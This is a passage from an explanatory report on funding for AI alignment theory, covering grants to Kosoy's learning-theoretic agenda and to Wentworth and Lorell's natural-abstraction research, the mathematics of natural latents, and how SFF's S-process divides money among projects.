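The Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER) is an Israeli non-profit run by David Manheim. Manheim's *ALTER Israel* (2022) reported that by mid-2022 it had hired a researcher to work on Kosoy's agenda. Its funders at the time were SFF, the LTFF, the EA Infrastructure Fund and the FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund that depended on the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed that November. The EA Forum's *Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience* puts the Future Fund's grant to ALTER at $320,000, most of which ALTER returned.

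To replace this money, ALTER secured a promise of funding for a researcher on the learning-theoretic agenda and began recruiting (ALTER, 2023). The promise came from a donor lottery, in which donors pool their money and a random draw decides which of them will allocate it.

Lightspeed Grants then awarded ALTER $339,900, in instalments of $316,900 and $23,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) lists the purpose as "General Support", but this is SFF's usual label and gives little indication of what the applicant proposed. According to the EA Forum's entry, the $316,900 was directed to learning-theoretic AI. That entry isn't entirely reliable, since it describes ALTER's funding "as of July 2022" but includes this grant from 2023. Still, it seems more likely than not that the $316,900 was for the agenda, so the total below includes it and leaves out the $23,000.

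ALTER has also received $423,000 from SFF and more than $150,000 from EA Funds, according to the same entry. Some of this presumably paid for the researcher it hired in 2022. But ALTER also worked on infectious disease policy, the Biological Weapons Convention and iodised salt in Israel, so there is no good basis for estimating how much of the money went to Kosoy's agenda.

By the end of 2023 the agenda had a separate programme in the United States. ALTER (2023) announced that the programme was independent of ALTER, had Ashgro as its fiscal sponsor, and had hired the researcher Gergely Szucs. The programme's donation page, *LTER (Learning-Theoretic Employment and Resources) Project*, says that Kosoy managed the research, Manheim handled operations, and the project employed Szucs and Alexander Appel. The project later changed its name to *Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL) Project*.

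The separation makes the later grants easier to interpret, although the two organisations still shared people. In another update, ALTER said that the American work had "promising directions but no additional concrete outputs" over the previous half year. A funder that wanted results every six months would have been discouraged, but Kosoy and Appel's main theorems on regret came later.

### Public money from Britain

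ARIA supported the agenda through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that uses mathematical models and proofs to verify critical systems. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists "Learning-Theoretic AI Safety", led by Kosoy at ALTER, among 22 projects in the programme's theory strand.

The strand had a narrower goal than Kosoy's. ARIA wanted a precise, dissertation-length definition of one or more formal languages for describing the world and the safety requirements an AI system must meet. People, and later AI systems, would use these languages to write proof certificates, which are arguments that a computer can check efficiently. Each certificate would show that a particular controller satisfies its specification in a particular model of the world.

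Kosoy's work still fits this goal. She also wants proofs of safety, and ARIA was looking for new ways to represent different sources of uncertainty. ARIA lists imprecise probability, the field that credal sets come from, among the fields it recruited from. It could therefore have good reason to fund Kosoy without expecting her to solve alignment.

The grant was almost certainly the £345,117 awarded to Ashgro for 12 months from 23 September 2024. ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2024) lists it under Safeguarded AI without naming the project, but ALTER (2024) states that the ARIA contract for Kosoy's research was with Ashgro. It adds that ALTER, as a subcontractor, employed Kosoy and provided a little of Manheim's time for management.

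The grant was worth roughly $459,000 at the exchange rate of the time, about $1.33 to the pound. This was large for the strand. Innovate UK's competition notice, *Safeguarded AI*, gives a first-year budget of up to £3.5 million for 10 to 16 awards, or about £220,000 to £350,000 each. Only three of the Safeguarded AI grants that ARIA signed that quarter were larger.

ARIA seems to have paid the money gradually. Its next list of large payments, also in *Procurement Pipeline* (2024), shows £28,458 to Ashgro in December 2024, and *Procurement Pipeline* (2025) shows another £93,072 in January 2025. If both were for Kosoy's project, ARIA had paid about 35% of the grant by the end of March, a little over halfway through the 12 months. The lists omit payments below £25,000, so the real share may be higher. ARIA now marks the project as closed, along with six others in the strand, and the full £345,117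 is best read as the maximum the group could have received.

### SFF, Open Philanthropy and the AI Security Institute

In its 2025 round, SFF recommended $140,000 for CORAL and $82,000 for ALTER, both as general support. CORAL's total included a $50,000 Speculation Grant, a fast grant that SFF makes before its main round, and the main round added the other $90,000. ALTER's total consisted of a $60,000 Speculation Grant and a $22,000 matching pledge.

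The $140,000 clearly counts as money for the agenda, because CORAL does nothing else. It is less clear whether the $82,000 counts, because ALTER (2026) describes policy work on the overlap between AI and biology, and a prize for AI safety research done in Israel on any subject.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz was one of three evaluators on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) "Freedom Track" that year. SFF reports that this track supplied all of ALTER's recommendation and $71,000 of CORAL's. Another $47,000 for CORAL came from the main track, and $22,000 from an average of all the evaluators' judgements. SFF published the figures by track, not by person, so they don't show whether Mowshowitz favoured either group.

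Kosoy's Manifund bid lists five funders: ARIA, the LTFF, MIRI, SFF and a donor lottery managed by the charity Effective Ventures. Open Philanthropy and the UK AI Security Institute are not on the list, but it covers only one year, so either may have funded the agenda at another time.

By 2026, Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in AI safety, had supported some infra-Bayesian research by helping to pay for Kosoy and Pathak's work on robust bandits. Their paper alone doesn't establish a direct grant to CORAL, because the money may have gone to Kosoy, to Pathak, or through an intermediary.

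### How much research the money could buy

The table lists the grants whose amounts are known, except Melgaard's, which is too small to matter. The last column shows how much of each grant counts as funding for the agenda.

| Date | Funder | Recipient | Award | Stated purpose and term | Counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | LTFF | Kosoy | $100,000 | Mathematical theory of AI alignment; no term | $100,000 |
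| 2023 | Lightspeed Grants | ALTER | $339,900 | General support; no term | $316,900 |
| September 2024 | ARIA | Ashgro, for Kosoy's project | £345,117 | Research for Safeguarded AI; 12 months | about $459,000 |
| 2025 | SFF | CORAL, through Ashgro | $140,000 | General support; no term | $140,000 |
| 2025 | SFF | ALTER | $82,000 | General support; no term | $0 |
| **Total** | | | | | **about $1,016,000** |

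The traced funding for the five years totals less than Coefficient Giving's average grant in 2025. This total excludes any money from SFF's 2026 round.

To convert dollars into research time, the best available guide is Kosoy's own statement that the group spent about $400,000 in a year. Her bid names two researchers, herself and Appel. That gives $200,000 per researcher-year, including overheads:

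$1,016,000 ÷ $200,000 ≈ 5 researcher-years.

If Szucs was also paid for that whole year, the cost falls to about $133,000 per researcher, and the same money funds seven to eight researcher-years. If Lightspeed's grant was for ALTER's general work, only $699,000 remains, enough for about three and a half researcher-years at the higher cost. Independent researchers can be much cheaper. Melgaard's grant, which has no institution to support, works out at £38,400 a year.

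Five researcher-years over five years equals one full-time mathematician. More people than that worked on the agenda. MIRI, the donor lottery and any later LTFF grant presumably covered much of the difference.

Kosoy wanted to add a third researcher to CORAL. The Manifund bid would have covered about a year of salary, employment costs, overheads and conference travel. The researcher would have worked on learning in worlds made of separate parts, on agents that reason about their own reasoning, or on the grain of truth problem.

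The bid raised nothing and received no comments. This is only weak evidence about what funders thought of the agenda, since several were already funding CORAL through other channels. ALTER, too, said in 2024 that it lacked the money to support promising safety researchers directly. It gave this and the war as reasons for slow progress in building up AI safety research in Israel.

Kosoy presented both money and hiring as constraints. She thought the project might fail in three ways: the group might not find a suitable researcher, the researcher it hired might not be skilled enough, or the chosen research direction might not work. She had already remarked in 2023 on the shortage of competent researchers. A larger grant would have paid for a search, but probably few people could do the job.

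## Natural abstractions: the hypothesis, the mathematics and the grants

Kosoy studies how an ideal agent should learn and act. John Wentworth, another alignment theorist who relied on the LTFF and SFF, studies the concepts an agent ends up using. His natural abstraction hypothesis is that very different minds in the same world will settle on roughly the same high-level concepts, such as "tree" or "temperature". He developed much of the recent mathematics with David Lorell.

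If the hypothesis is true, one part of alignment becomes much easier. Suppose a developer wants an AI to look after trees. She can't list every arrangement of atoms that counts as a tree, so she needs the AI to have a concept that matches hers. *Convergence of abstractions* outlines how the same idea might apply to human values. If an AI's model of the world already represented those values accurately enough, engineers could build a relatively simple optimiser around the model and point it at that representation. Proponents say this is far from a sufficient plan for safe superintelligence, but think it could be a key stage in one.

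### Three claims in one hypothesis

The hypothesis, as set out by Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, combines three claims:

1. For most systems, the information that matters far away is much simpler than the system itself.
2. These simple summaries are the high-level concepts that people typically use.
3. A wide variety of minds will learn to use approximately the same summaries.

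"Far away" can mean distant in space, time or some other sense. A complete record of 1,000 coin flips takes 1,000 bits. But the order of the flips doesn't help predict the same coin's next 1,000 flips, so someone predicting them needs only the number of heads so far, which is one of 1,001 values and fits in 10 bits.

Wentworth's telephone theorem, named after the children's game, concerns why so little information survives over a distance. He listed it among the main products of his first six months on the project. A message that passes along a chain can lose information about its origin but can't regain it, and over a long enough chain, only information that every step passes on exactly survives. For example, if each step copies one bit perfectly and flips a second bit with probability 1%, the second bit carries about 0.92 bits of information about its original value after one step. After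 100 steps it carries about 0.013 bits, while the first bit is intact.

The three claims could be true or false independently. AI systems might converge on the same concepts as each other but not on ours, which would be little help to a developer who wants to give them human goals. Or the world might have many good summaries, with each kind of mind using different ones.

In slides for a talk, Wentworth argues that low-dimensional summaries must exist fairly often, or science couldn't work the way it does. This is decent evidence for the first claim but weaker evidence for the third, because human scientists share the same kind of brain and senses, and often the same textbooks.

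Wentworth wanted to test the hypothesis directly. The project's ultimate goal was an "abstraction thermometer", which Wentworth described as an algorithm that could reliably identify the abstractions in an environment and represent them in a standard format. Researchers could then use it to measure abstractions in the real world. To build it, they first needed a precise definition of an abstraction.

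### Natural latents

A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses to explain observations but that nobody observes directly. A physicist who measures the speeds of some gas molecules might explain them with the gas's temperature, which is then a latent variable in the physicist's model.

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) defines a type of latent variable that is a good candidate for a shared concept. A latent variable Λ is a natural latent over two parts of a system, X₁ and X₂, if it meets two conditions.

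Mediation means that the parts are independent of each other given Λ:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).

Once someone knows Λ, seeing one part reveals nothing more about the other.

Redundancy means that someone could work out Λ from either part alone:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

Temperature nearly meets both conditions in a gas at equilibrium. A physicist could estimate it precisely from any moderately large chunk of the gas. Once the physicist knows the temperature, the exact positions and speeds of the molecules in one chunk reveal almost nothing about those in a distant chunk.

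Real systems rarely meet the conditions exactly, so the theory measures the errors in bits. The entropy H(Λ | X₁) is the uncertainty about Λ that remains after someone sees X₁. It is 1 bit for a fair coin flip nobody has seen, and 0 for something already known. The mutual information I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) is how much the two parts still reveal about each other once Λ is known. An approximate natural latent satisfies

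I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) ≤ ε_med, H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε_red and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε_red,

where both errors are small.

A looser form of redundancy requires only that Λ be recoverable when any one part is missing. For instance, any 999 of 1,000 rolls of a loaded die give nearly the same estimate of its bias. Wentworth and Lorell's theorems use the stricter form, in which each part must be enough by itself. With only two parts, the forms are identical, because leaving one out leaves only the other.

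### A coin in numbers

Suppose a mint makes two types of coin in equal numbers. One type lands heads 60% of the time and the other 40%. Someone picks a coin without knowing its type and flips it in two equal batches. Call the results X₁ and X₂, and let Λ be the coin's type.

Mediation holds exactly, because the flips of a given coin are independent, so someone who knows the coin's type learns nothing new about the second batch from the first.

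Redundancy depends on batch size. Before any flips, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about the type. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 60% type by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. A typical batch of 100 flips from that type has 60 heads and 40 tails, so the odds reach 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1.

| Flips in each batch | Chance of guessing the type correctly from one batch | Average uncertainty left after seeing one batch |
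|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.97 bits |
| 10 | 73% | 0.75 bits |
| 100 | 98% | 0.083 bits |
| 400 | 99.997% | 0.0001 bits |

The coin's type is therefore an excellent natural latent over two batches of 400 flips but a useless one over two single flips of the same coin. Wentworth and Lorell make a similar point about 1,000 rolls of a die. If each roll counts as a separate part, their theorem gives a poor guarantee because the error it allows grows with the number of parts. Dividing the rolls into two batches of 500 gives a much better guarantee.

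Their own coin example is harder. Carol has a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which shows whether most flips were heads or tails. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two medians nearly always match unless the coin is close to fair. On average, someone who sees only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median.

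A rough calculation confirms this figure. With 1,000 flips, an estimate of the coin's bias is accurate to about 0.03 either way. About 6% of possible coins are within 0.03 of fair, and for those the median is close to a toss-up, so its entropy is about 1 bit. Multiplying 6% by 1 bit gives about 0.06 bits.

Carol's median isn't a natural latent, because it doesn't mediate. Even once we know that both batches are mostly heads, seeing 950 heads in the first makes about 950 in the second far more likely than 550. The coin's bias does mediate between the batches. The main theorem is about how a latent that mediates, like the bias, is related to one that is redundant, like the median.

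### Translating between two models

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine pointed out that models can make the same predictions while having completely different internal structures, which is a problem for anyone comparing two minds. Wentworth and Lorell look for conditions under which models that make the same predictions cannot differ in this way.

Suppose Alice and Bob make identical predictions about X₁ and X₂. Alice explains the connection between them with a latent Λ_A, and Bob with a latent Λ_B. Each latent mediates between X₁ and X₂ in its owner's model, but Alice knows nothing else about Bob's model. She wants to be sure that anyone who knew the value of Bob's latent could work out the value of hers.

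A natural latent gives Alice this guarantee because Λ_B accounts for everything X₁ and X₂ have in common. Λ_A can be recovered from either part alone, so it is one of those things, and Λ_B must contain it.

The same argument in terms of entropy has two steps. For any four random variables Λ_A, Λ_B, X₁ and X₂,

H(Λ_A | Λ_B) ≤ I(Λ_A; X₁ | Λ_B) + H(Λ_A | X₁), and

I(Λ_A; X₁ | Λ_B) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ_B) + H(Λ_A | X₂).

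Putting the second line into the first gives

H(Λ_A | Λ_B) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red,

where ε_med is the mediation error of Bob's latent and ε_red is the redundancy error of Alice's. If both errors are zero, Bob's latent fixes Alice's completely.

In the mint example with batches of 100, the ceiling is 0 + 2 × 0.083, or about 0.17 bits. With batches of 400, it is about 0.0002 bits. For Carol's coin, the general formula gives a ceiling of 0.12 bits on the uncertainty about the median that remains for someone who knows the bias. But Carol's median is an exact function of the first batch, so only the second batch contributes an error, and the ceiling falls to 0.058 bits.

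Natural latents are also the only latents that give Alice her guarantee. Bob might ignore coin types and memorise the first batch. His latent is then X₁, which mediates trivially because X₂ adds no information about X₁ once X₁ is known. For Alice's latent to be a function of his, it must be recoverable from X₁. Bob could instead have memorised X₂, so her latent must also be recoverable from X₂. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

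If Alice and Bob both use natural latents over the same two parts, each latent determines the other, so the two differ only in their labels. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, because every other mediator contains all of its information, and the largest redundant latent, because it determines every other redundant latent.

The useful case for alignment is where Alice is a person and Bob is an AI. The redundancy condition then applies only to the person's concept. If the AI's latents fully explained the connection between the two parts, they would already contain that concept, so an engineer wouldn't have to design the AI to think in human terms.

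### What the theorem assumes

The theorem allows for errors in mediation and redundancy, but it requires Alice and Bob to make exactly the same predictions about the two parts. They can disagree about everything else, which makes the condition easier to meet. But much of the worry about alignment concerns AI systems that predict the world better than people do, and the condition would fail in the areas where they do.

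Alice and Bob must also agree on how to divide the system into parts. This choice can matter a lot. In the mint example, the coin's type is a natural latent over large batches of flips but not over single flips. The theorem would guarantee nothing about the concepts of an AI that divided the world in an unfamiliar way, so part of the original question about shared concepts becomes whether AIs and humans divide the world into the same parts.

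Another limitation is that entropy ignores computing effort. If Bob's latent is the product of two very large prime numbers, it determines both primes, but finding them could take enormous computation. An AI's internal state might likewise determine a human concept that is too hard to compute from it in practice. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge the related difficulty that two agents who want to communicate must still work out which words refer to natural latents over which parts of the world.

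Many systems have no natural latent. Suppose two sensors each report "hot" or "cold" equally often and agree 90% of the time. Because every combination of readings is possible, an observer could work out nothing with certainty from either sensor alone except a constant. A constant explains none of the 0.53 bits of information that the sensors share. The first sensor's reading would be a perfect mediator, but someone who saw only the second sensor would have 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it, so neither candidate comes close to meeting both conditions.

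An exact natural latent exists only if the two parts obey some deterministic constraint and are independent given its value. Noise usually rules this out, so the interesting cases tend to be approximate. In the chain of copied bits, for example, the perfectly copied bit is an approximate natural latent between the start of the chain and its hundredth step, with no redundancy error and a mediation error of about 0.013 bits. Wentworth and Lorell expect the same in any random process where some features of the state persist while the rest get scrambled.

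### Do different minds converge?

The theorem covers what happens if Alice uses a natural latent. It doesn't establish that she will, and the third claim in Wentworth's hypothesis depends on her using one.

Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that she often would. A system with limited room for information benefits from keeping only what it needs for prediction, which pushes it towards the smallest mediator. A system with missing or unreliable inputs benefits from tracking whatever it can recover from many of them, which pushes it towards the largest redundant latent. When a natural latent exists, it is both. The argument is plausible, but it describes tendencies, and a particular trained network may have plenty of spare capacity or reliable inputs.

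They also cite evidence that minds already converge on similar concepts. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, far too few to single out one meaning from all the conceivable ones, so they must have a short list of likely meanings before they hear the word. This is good evidence about people but a poor guide to AI systems, which don't share our evolutionary history.

The evidence from neural networks is more relevant. Researchers have found what appear to be representations of human concepts inside language models. Engineers can merge some networks into one that works. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the "Platonic representation hypothesis", that modern networks are converging on common internal representations.

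Each of these findings has a less interesting explanation. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so we would expect them to acquire people's concepts. Engineers usually merge networks that started as copies of the same model, which makes their compatibility much easier to explain. Networks trained separately may still learn from similar data.

Sceptics emphasise this last point most. They argue that current AI systems all learn from artefacts of human culture, such as photographs, text and code, which record the world at the scale people live in. The networks may be converging on a statistical picture of that world, and a mind that learned from other data, or at another scale, might form different concepts.

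This is a serious objection to the claim about a wide variety of minds. It is less damaging to the hope for alignment, because the systems developers need to align learn largely from human data. If shared concepts come from shared data, developers still benefit as long as the data remains shared. They would have more reason to worry if future systems learned mostly from their own experiments or from each other.

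A better test would compare networks of different designs that learned about the same physical system through different sensors, from data that people had neither written nor selected. Researchers would then need to check for shared latents, not just general similarity. Two networks can both represent a dog as more like a wolf than a lorry without having any internal variable that meets Wentworth and Lorell's conditions.

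### Criticism of the programme

In their critique *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) separate the hypothesis that many systems learn similar abstractions from what they call the redundant information hypothesis, a particular mathematical account of those abstractions. This distinction matters for judging the programme because networks could converge for reasons unrelated to redundant information, and that convergence would not support Wentworth's mathematics. The mathematics could also be right about natural latents even if few minds used them.

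They also wrote formal proofs of several of Wentworth's results, including the telephone theorem, and criticised the programme's progress, relevance to alignment and research methods. Another researcher credited Wentworth with good intuitions and a vision for solving the whole problem, but found the technical ideas less impressive after studying them closely.

*Natural Latents* partly answers such criticism. It gives full proofs and explicit error bounds, and shows that, under its assumptions, no weaker conditions would guarantee translation. It makes much less progress on testing. The only system it analyses numerically is Carol's coin, and it provides no algorithm for finding natural latents in a trained network. The abstraction thermometer that Wentworth described in 2021 would need such an algorithm.

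A reader of *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* raised a different objection, accepting that some abstractions are useful but doubting that they are unique. If each phenomenon had only one natural theory, the reader argued, science wouldn't have so many competing schools. The reader was still fairly optimistic, because people might be able to search through an AI's many useful abstractions and find the human ones.

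The later theorem partly resolves this disagreement. A given pair of parts has at most one exact natural latent, apart from relabelling. But a scientist can divide the same system into parts in many ways, and each division can have its own natural latent or none. Two scientific schools that divide their subject differently might therefore both have natural concepts. That result fits the reader's position quite well, and someone would still have to search for the right abstraction.

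It is also unclear whether human values are natural in this sense. An AI could have a perfect concept of "tree" and still lack a clear concept of what its user wants. If the parts are individual people, a latent would have to be recoverable from any one of them to meet the redundancy condition, so it could include only values that they all share. Someone who wanted an AI to respect one person's values would need a different division, perhaps into that person's behaviour at different times. Even this might work only approximately, because people change their minds and contradict themselves.

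The *Natural abstractions* entry in an online version of the *Shallow Review* estimates that the area has the equivalent of 1 to 10 full-time researchers. Besides Wentworth and Lorell, it names Paul Colognese and Sam Eisenstat, whose theory of "condensation" is another mathematical account of concepts.

### The grants

Wentworth and Lorell thank the LTFF and SFF for funding their 2025 paper. Known grants to the two from 2019 to 2025 total $933,000, slightly less than the roughly $1 million traced to the learning-theoretic agenda.

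| Year | Funder | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | LTFF | Wentworth | $30,000 |
| 2021 | LTFF | Wentworth | $35,000 |
| 2022 | LTFF | Wentworth | $180,000 |
| 2023 | LTFF | Wentworth | $200,000 |
| 2025 | SFF | Wentworth | $258,000 |
| 2025 | SFF | Lorell | $230,000 |
| **Total** | | | **$933,000** |

The LTFF amounts are as reported. The paper's acknowledgement confirms that the fund supported the work, but not the amounts. At $200,000 per researcher-year, the figure CORAL's budget suggests, the total would pay for a little under five years of one person's research, though independent researchers may well cost less.

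The LTFF's grants to Wentworth grew over time. The first was for $30,000, when there was little published work to judge. The 2021 grant, for $35,000, came in the year he announced the natural abstraction project and set aside six months to concentrate on it. If the grant was for those six months, it was equivalent to $70,000 a year. The 2022 grant, for $180,000, was about five times the fund's average around that time. By then the fund's managers had several years of his work to judge.

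This pattern suits the LTFF's niche of early-stage and speculative projects. A manager who was unsure about the hypothesis could risk $30,000 on it, see what Wentworth produced, and decide whether to continue funding him. The larger grants show that the fund still thought the work was worth paying for after seeing some of it, but they don't show how likely its managers thought the hypothesis was to be true.

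SFF's 2025 recommendations for Wentworth and Lorell were for "general support" of research led by each of them, so neither had to commit to a particular theorem or experiment. Lightcone Infrastructure, a non-profit, received the money on their behalf. SFF had already awarded $200,000 of Wentworth's $258,000 and $130,000 of Lorell's $230,000 as Speculation Grants. Neither recommendation included a matching pledge.

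The breakdown published by the Survival and Flourishing Fund gives some idea of how broad their support was.

| Source of the recommendation | Wentworth | Lorell |
|---|---|---|
| Main Track | $108,000 | $80,000 |
| Freedom Track | $120,000 | $110,000 |
| Fairness Track | $0 | $0 |
| Average of all evaluators | $30,000 | $40,000 |

Two separate groups of evaluators recommended each grant, so neither depended on a single enthusiast. Together, the two grants made up about 1.4% of the $34.33 million that SFF recommended that year.

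In the wider area, SFF also recommended $593,000 in 2025 for the Eisenstat Research Program, more than it recommended for Wentworth and Lorell combined. Eisenstat's work on condensation belongs with natural abstractions, but the grant was general support for the whole programme, so there is no good way to tell how much of it to count as funding for natural abstractions.

On 3 October 2026, three days after announcing that year's recommendations, SFF withdrew its recommendation to fund Wentworth. According to Manifund, SFF said it had learned of public statements by him that it found "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF", and that its funders would not pay the rest of the money. SFF had already paid him a Speculation Grant, which the $933,000 total does not include.

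## The S-process: SFF, Lightspeed Grants and Lightcone Commons

SFF, Lightspeed Grants and Lightcone Commons all divide money using versions of one method, the S-process (short for "simulation process"). It suits alignment theory unusually well because one strong supporter on a panel is often enough to get a project funded. Few people can judge the mathematics, so a theory project may have one such supporter and several panel members with no opinion.

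### How the algorithm divides the money

Each evaluator draws a curve for every project they want to fund, showing how valuable the next dollar would be at each level of funding. The curve normally slopes downwards, because a project's first $50,000 might pay its only researcher while later money goes to less important things. The funder draws similar curves for the evaluators, showing how valuable it would be to let each one direct another dollar.

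The algorithm then goes through the evaluators in turn, each time giving a little of one evaluator's money to the project with the highest value on that evaluator's curves, given what the project has already received from everyone. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, evaluators in the 2023 version kept discussing the results, revising their curves and rerunning the simulation until their last meeting. They voted on what to discuss, but not on who got the money. The funders could also adjust the final amounts.

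Suppose a funder has $300,000 and trusts two evaluators, Ana and Ben, equally, so each directs $150,000. For simplicity, they allocate the money in blocks of $50,000. The table shows how much each evaluator values a dollar in a project's first, second and third block.

| Project | Ana's values | Ben's values |
|---|---|---|
| Theory project | 10, 7, 2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Interpretability lab | 6, 4, 2 | 9, 7, 6 |
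| Policy institute | 5, 3, 1 | 8, 5, 2 |

If Ana goes first, the turns are:

1. Ana funds the theory project's first block, which she values at 10.
2. Ben funds the lab's first block (9).
3. Ana funds the theory project's second block (7).
4. Ben funds the policy institute's first block (8).
5. Ana funds the lab's second block (4), because she values a third block of theory at only 2.
6. Ben funds the lab's third block (6).

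The theory project gets $100,000, even though Ben thinks it is worthless. It gets the same amount if Ben goes first, but the lab and the policy institute then get $100,000 each instead of $150,000 and $50,000.

The funder could also trust Ana less without reducing the theory project's grant. If Ana directed $100,000 and Ben $200,000, all three projects would still get the amounts listed above, because Ben would pay for the block of lab funding that Ana had covered. The theory project's grant would shrink only if Ana's budget fell below $100,000.

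Other ways of combining the same opinions are less kind to it:

| Method | Theory project | Lab | Policy institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking turns, Ana first | $100,000 | $150,000 | $50,000 |
| Averaging the two sets of curves | $50,000 | $150,000 | $100,000 |
| Funding only what a majority supports | $0 | $150,000 | $150,000 |

With two evaluators, a majority means both, so Ben's indifference is as good as a veto.

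The difference grows with the size of the panel. If each of twelve evaluators independently has a 10% chance of appreciating a theory project, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%. The chance that at least seven do is about 1 in 20,000.

The same arithmetic also favours bad projects. If each evaluator has a 5% chance of badly overrating a weak project, the chance that at least one of the twelve does so is about 46%. A funder who uses the S-process accepts more of these mistakes in exchange for missing fewer good projects that most people overlook. That's probably a good trade when the grants are small and the worst outcome is a year of unproductive mathematics, but it is a worse one for projects that could do real harm.

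Evaluators can also misstate their views. Ana could claim to value only the theory project and leave Ben to fund the lab, which would raise the theory project to $150,000 and cut the lab to $100,000. By her true values she would gain nothing here, since she values both blocks at 2, but with other numbers she would. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, accepts that people can game the system somewhat, but argues that they can't do so without being obvious. Mowshowitz has been an SFF evaluator four times and thinks SFF is unusually good at shutting out people who try.

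### What happened in SFF's 2025 round

In 2025 SFF had six evaluators in its Main Track, three in its Freedom Track and three in its Fairness Track. It created an artificial thirteenth evaluator, the "Synthetic Mean Recommender", by averaging everyone's curves so that each person had equal influence. This evaluator accounted for $3.58 million of the $34.33 million total, and its allocations give a rough idea of what the panel as a whole would have funded.

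The tracks did not get money in proportion to their number of evaluators. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), the Main Track's evaluators directed $14.97 million, or about $2.5 million each. The Freedom Track's evaluators directed $13.99 million, about $4.7 million each, and the Fairness Track's evaluators directed $1.8 million, about $0.6 million each. SFF had expected the Freedom Track to direct only $2–4 million. A theorist therefore needs a supporter whom the funder also trusts.

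The recommendations for five recipients that do alignment theory, or support it among other work, show how differently the money could arise.

| Recipient | Main Track | Freedom Track | Averaged evaluator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenstat Research Program | $251,000 | $195,000 | $147,000 | $593,000 |
| James Payor | $105,000 | $34,000 | $63,000 | $202,000 |
| Agent Foundations Field Network, technical research | $43,000 | $97,000 | $25,000 | $165,000 |
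| PIBBSS | $12,000 | $1,002,000 | $0 | $1,014,000 |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $1,607,000 |

The Fairness Track recommended nothing for any of them.

The Eisenstat Research Program had fairly broad support. Evaluators in two tracks wanted to fund it, and it did well enough on the averaged curves to get another $147,000. A more conventional committee might well have funded it too.

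PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems), a research organisation, got 99% of its recommended funding from the Freedom Track. At most three people, and perhaps only one, were responsible for that money. The S-process makes this possible, while a majority vote would usually prevent it. SFF says that it prefers projects that at least one evaluator is excited about, and that its recommendations don't represent the group's average opinion.

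The averaged evaluator's $0 does not necessarily mean rejection, because the curves depend on how much money a project already has. Once the Freedom Track had recommended a million dollars for PIBBSS, the average evaluator might have seen little use for more.

The $1,014,000 recommendation for PIBBSS was also less generous than it looks, because it guaranteed no new money unless PIBBSS found other donors. Of the total, $994,000 was a pledge to match outside donations dollar for dollar, with a deadline of 30 June 2026. The remaining $20,000 equalled a Speculation Grant that SFF had already awarded. The same was true of MIRI, whose $1,607,000 consisted of a $1,392,000 matching pledge and a $215,000 Speculation Grant. The algorithm also boosted applicants who asked for matching pledges by counting the benefit of the outside money they would have to raise. That may explain part of the Freedom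 Track's large figures.

Evaluators who strongly object to a recommendation can publicly disown it, but this doesn't stop the grant. In 2025 SFF recommended $667,000 for the biotechnology company Ovelle Bio despite at least two such objections. None of the theory recommendations in the table had any.

### Speculation Grants

A full SFF round takes six to eight months, which is a long time for a researcher with no salary. Speculation Grants are faster because about 40 "Speculators" can each approve grants from a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 without waiting for the round. Most organisations get the money within a month of approval. The Speculators' combined budget is about $20 million, up from $4 million when the programme began, according to Manifund.

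SFF normally deducts a Speculation Grant from the later recommendation. The Eisenstat Research Program had a Speculation Grant of $20,000, so $573,000 of its $593,000 recommendation was still to come. If the Speculation Grant is larger than the recommendation, the recipient keeps all of it. Payor had been awarded $210,000 and the evaluators later recommended $202,000, so he was due no more but kept the extra $8,000.

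SFF later refills Speculators' budgets for grants that the evaluators endorse, which rewards Speculators for predicting what the evaluators will like. Speculators sometimes grant more than the evaluators think they should. In 2025, the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute had a Speculation Grant of $235,000, but the evaluators recommended only $85,000. Across the round, such excesses came to $0.59 million, compared with $6.15 million of Speculation Grants that SFF had paid and the evaluators then endorsed. The $0.59 million is slightly too low, because it seems to leave out any organisations that got no recommendation.

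The programme now also acts as a filter, because an applicant needs a Speculation Grant to be sure of a place in the main round. Evaluators can add other applications, but SFF says that this is rare and that over 95% of the applications in past rounds had a Speculation Grant. Theoretical work can still pass this filter fairly easily, because only one of about 40 people has to approve it. In 2026, SFF also required independent researchers to have an agreement with a fiscal sponsor before applying.

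### Lightspeed Grants

Oliver Habryka's organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, ran Lightspeed Grants as an attempt to make the S-process quicker and easier for applicants. The programme opened in June 2023 with about five evaluators and a budget of $5 million, mostly from Tallinn. Applicants could ask for $5,000 to $5 million. The form was supposed to take one to two hours, and individuals could apply without first finding a fiscal sponsor.

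Lightspeed promised decisions within 60 days of applying, or 14 days for people who opted into faster "venture grants". It seems to have roughly kept the 60-day promise but broken the 14-day one for many applicants. On 29 July, more than three weeks after applications closed, it told over 200 people who had opted in that it was no longer making venture grants and that they would have to wait for the main decisions in August.

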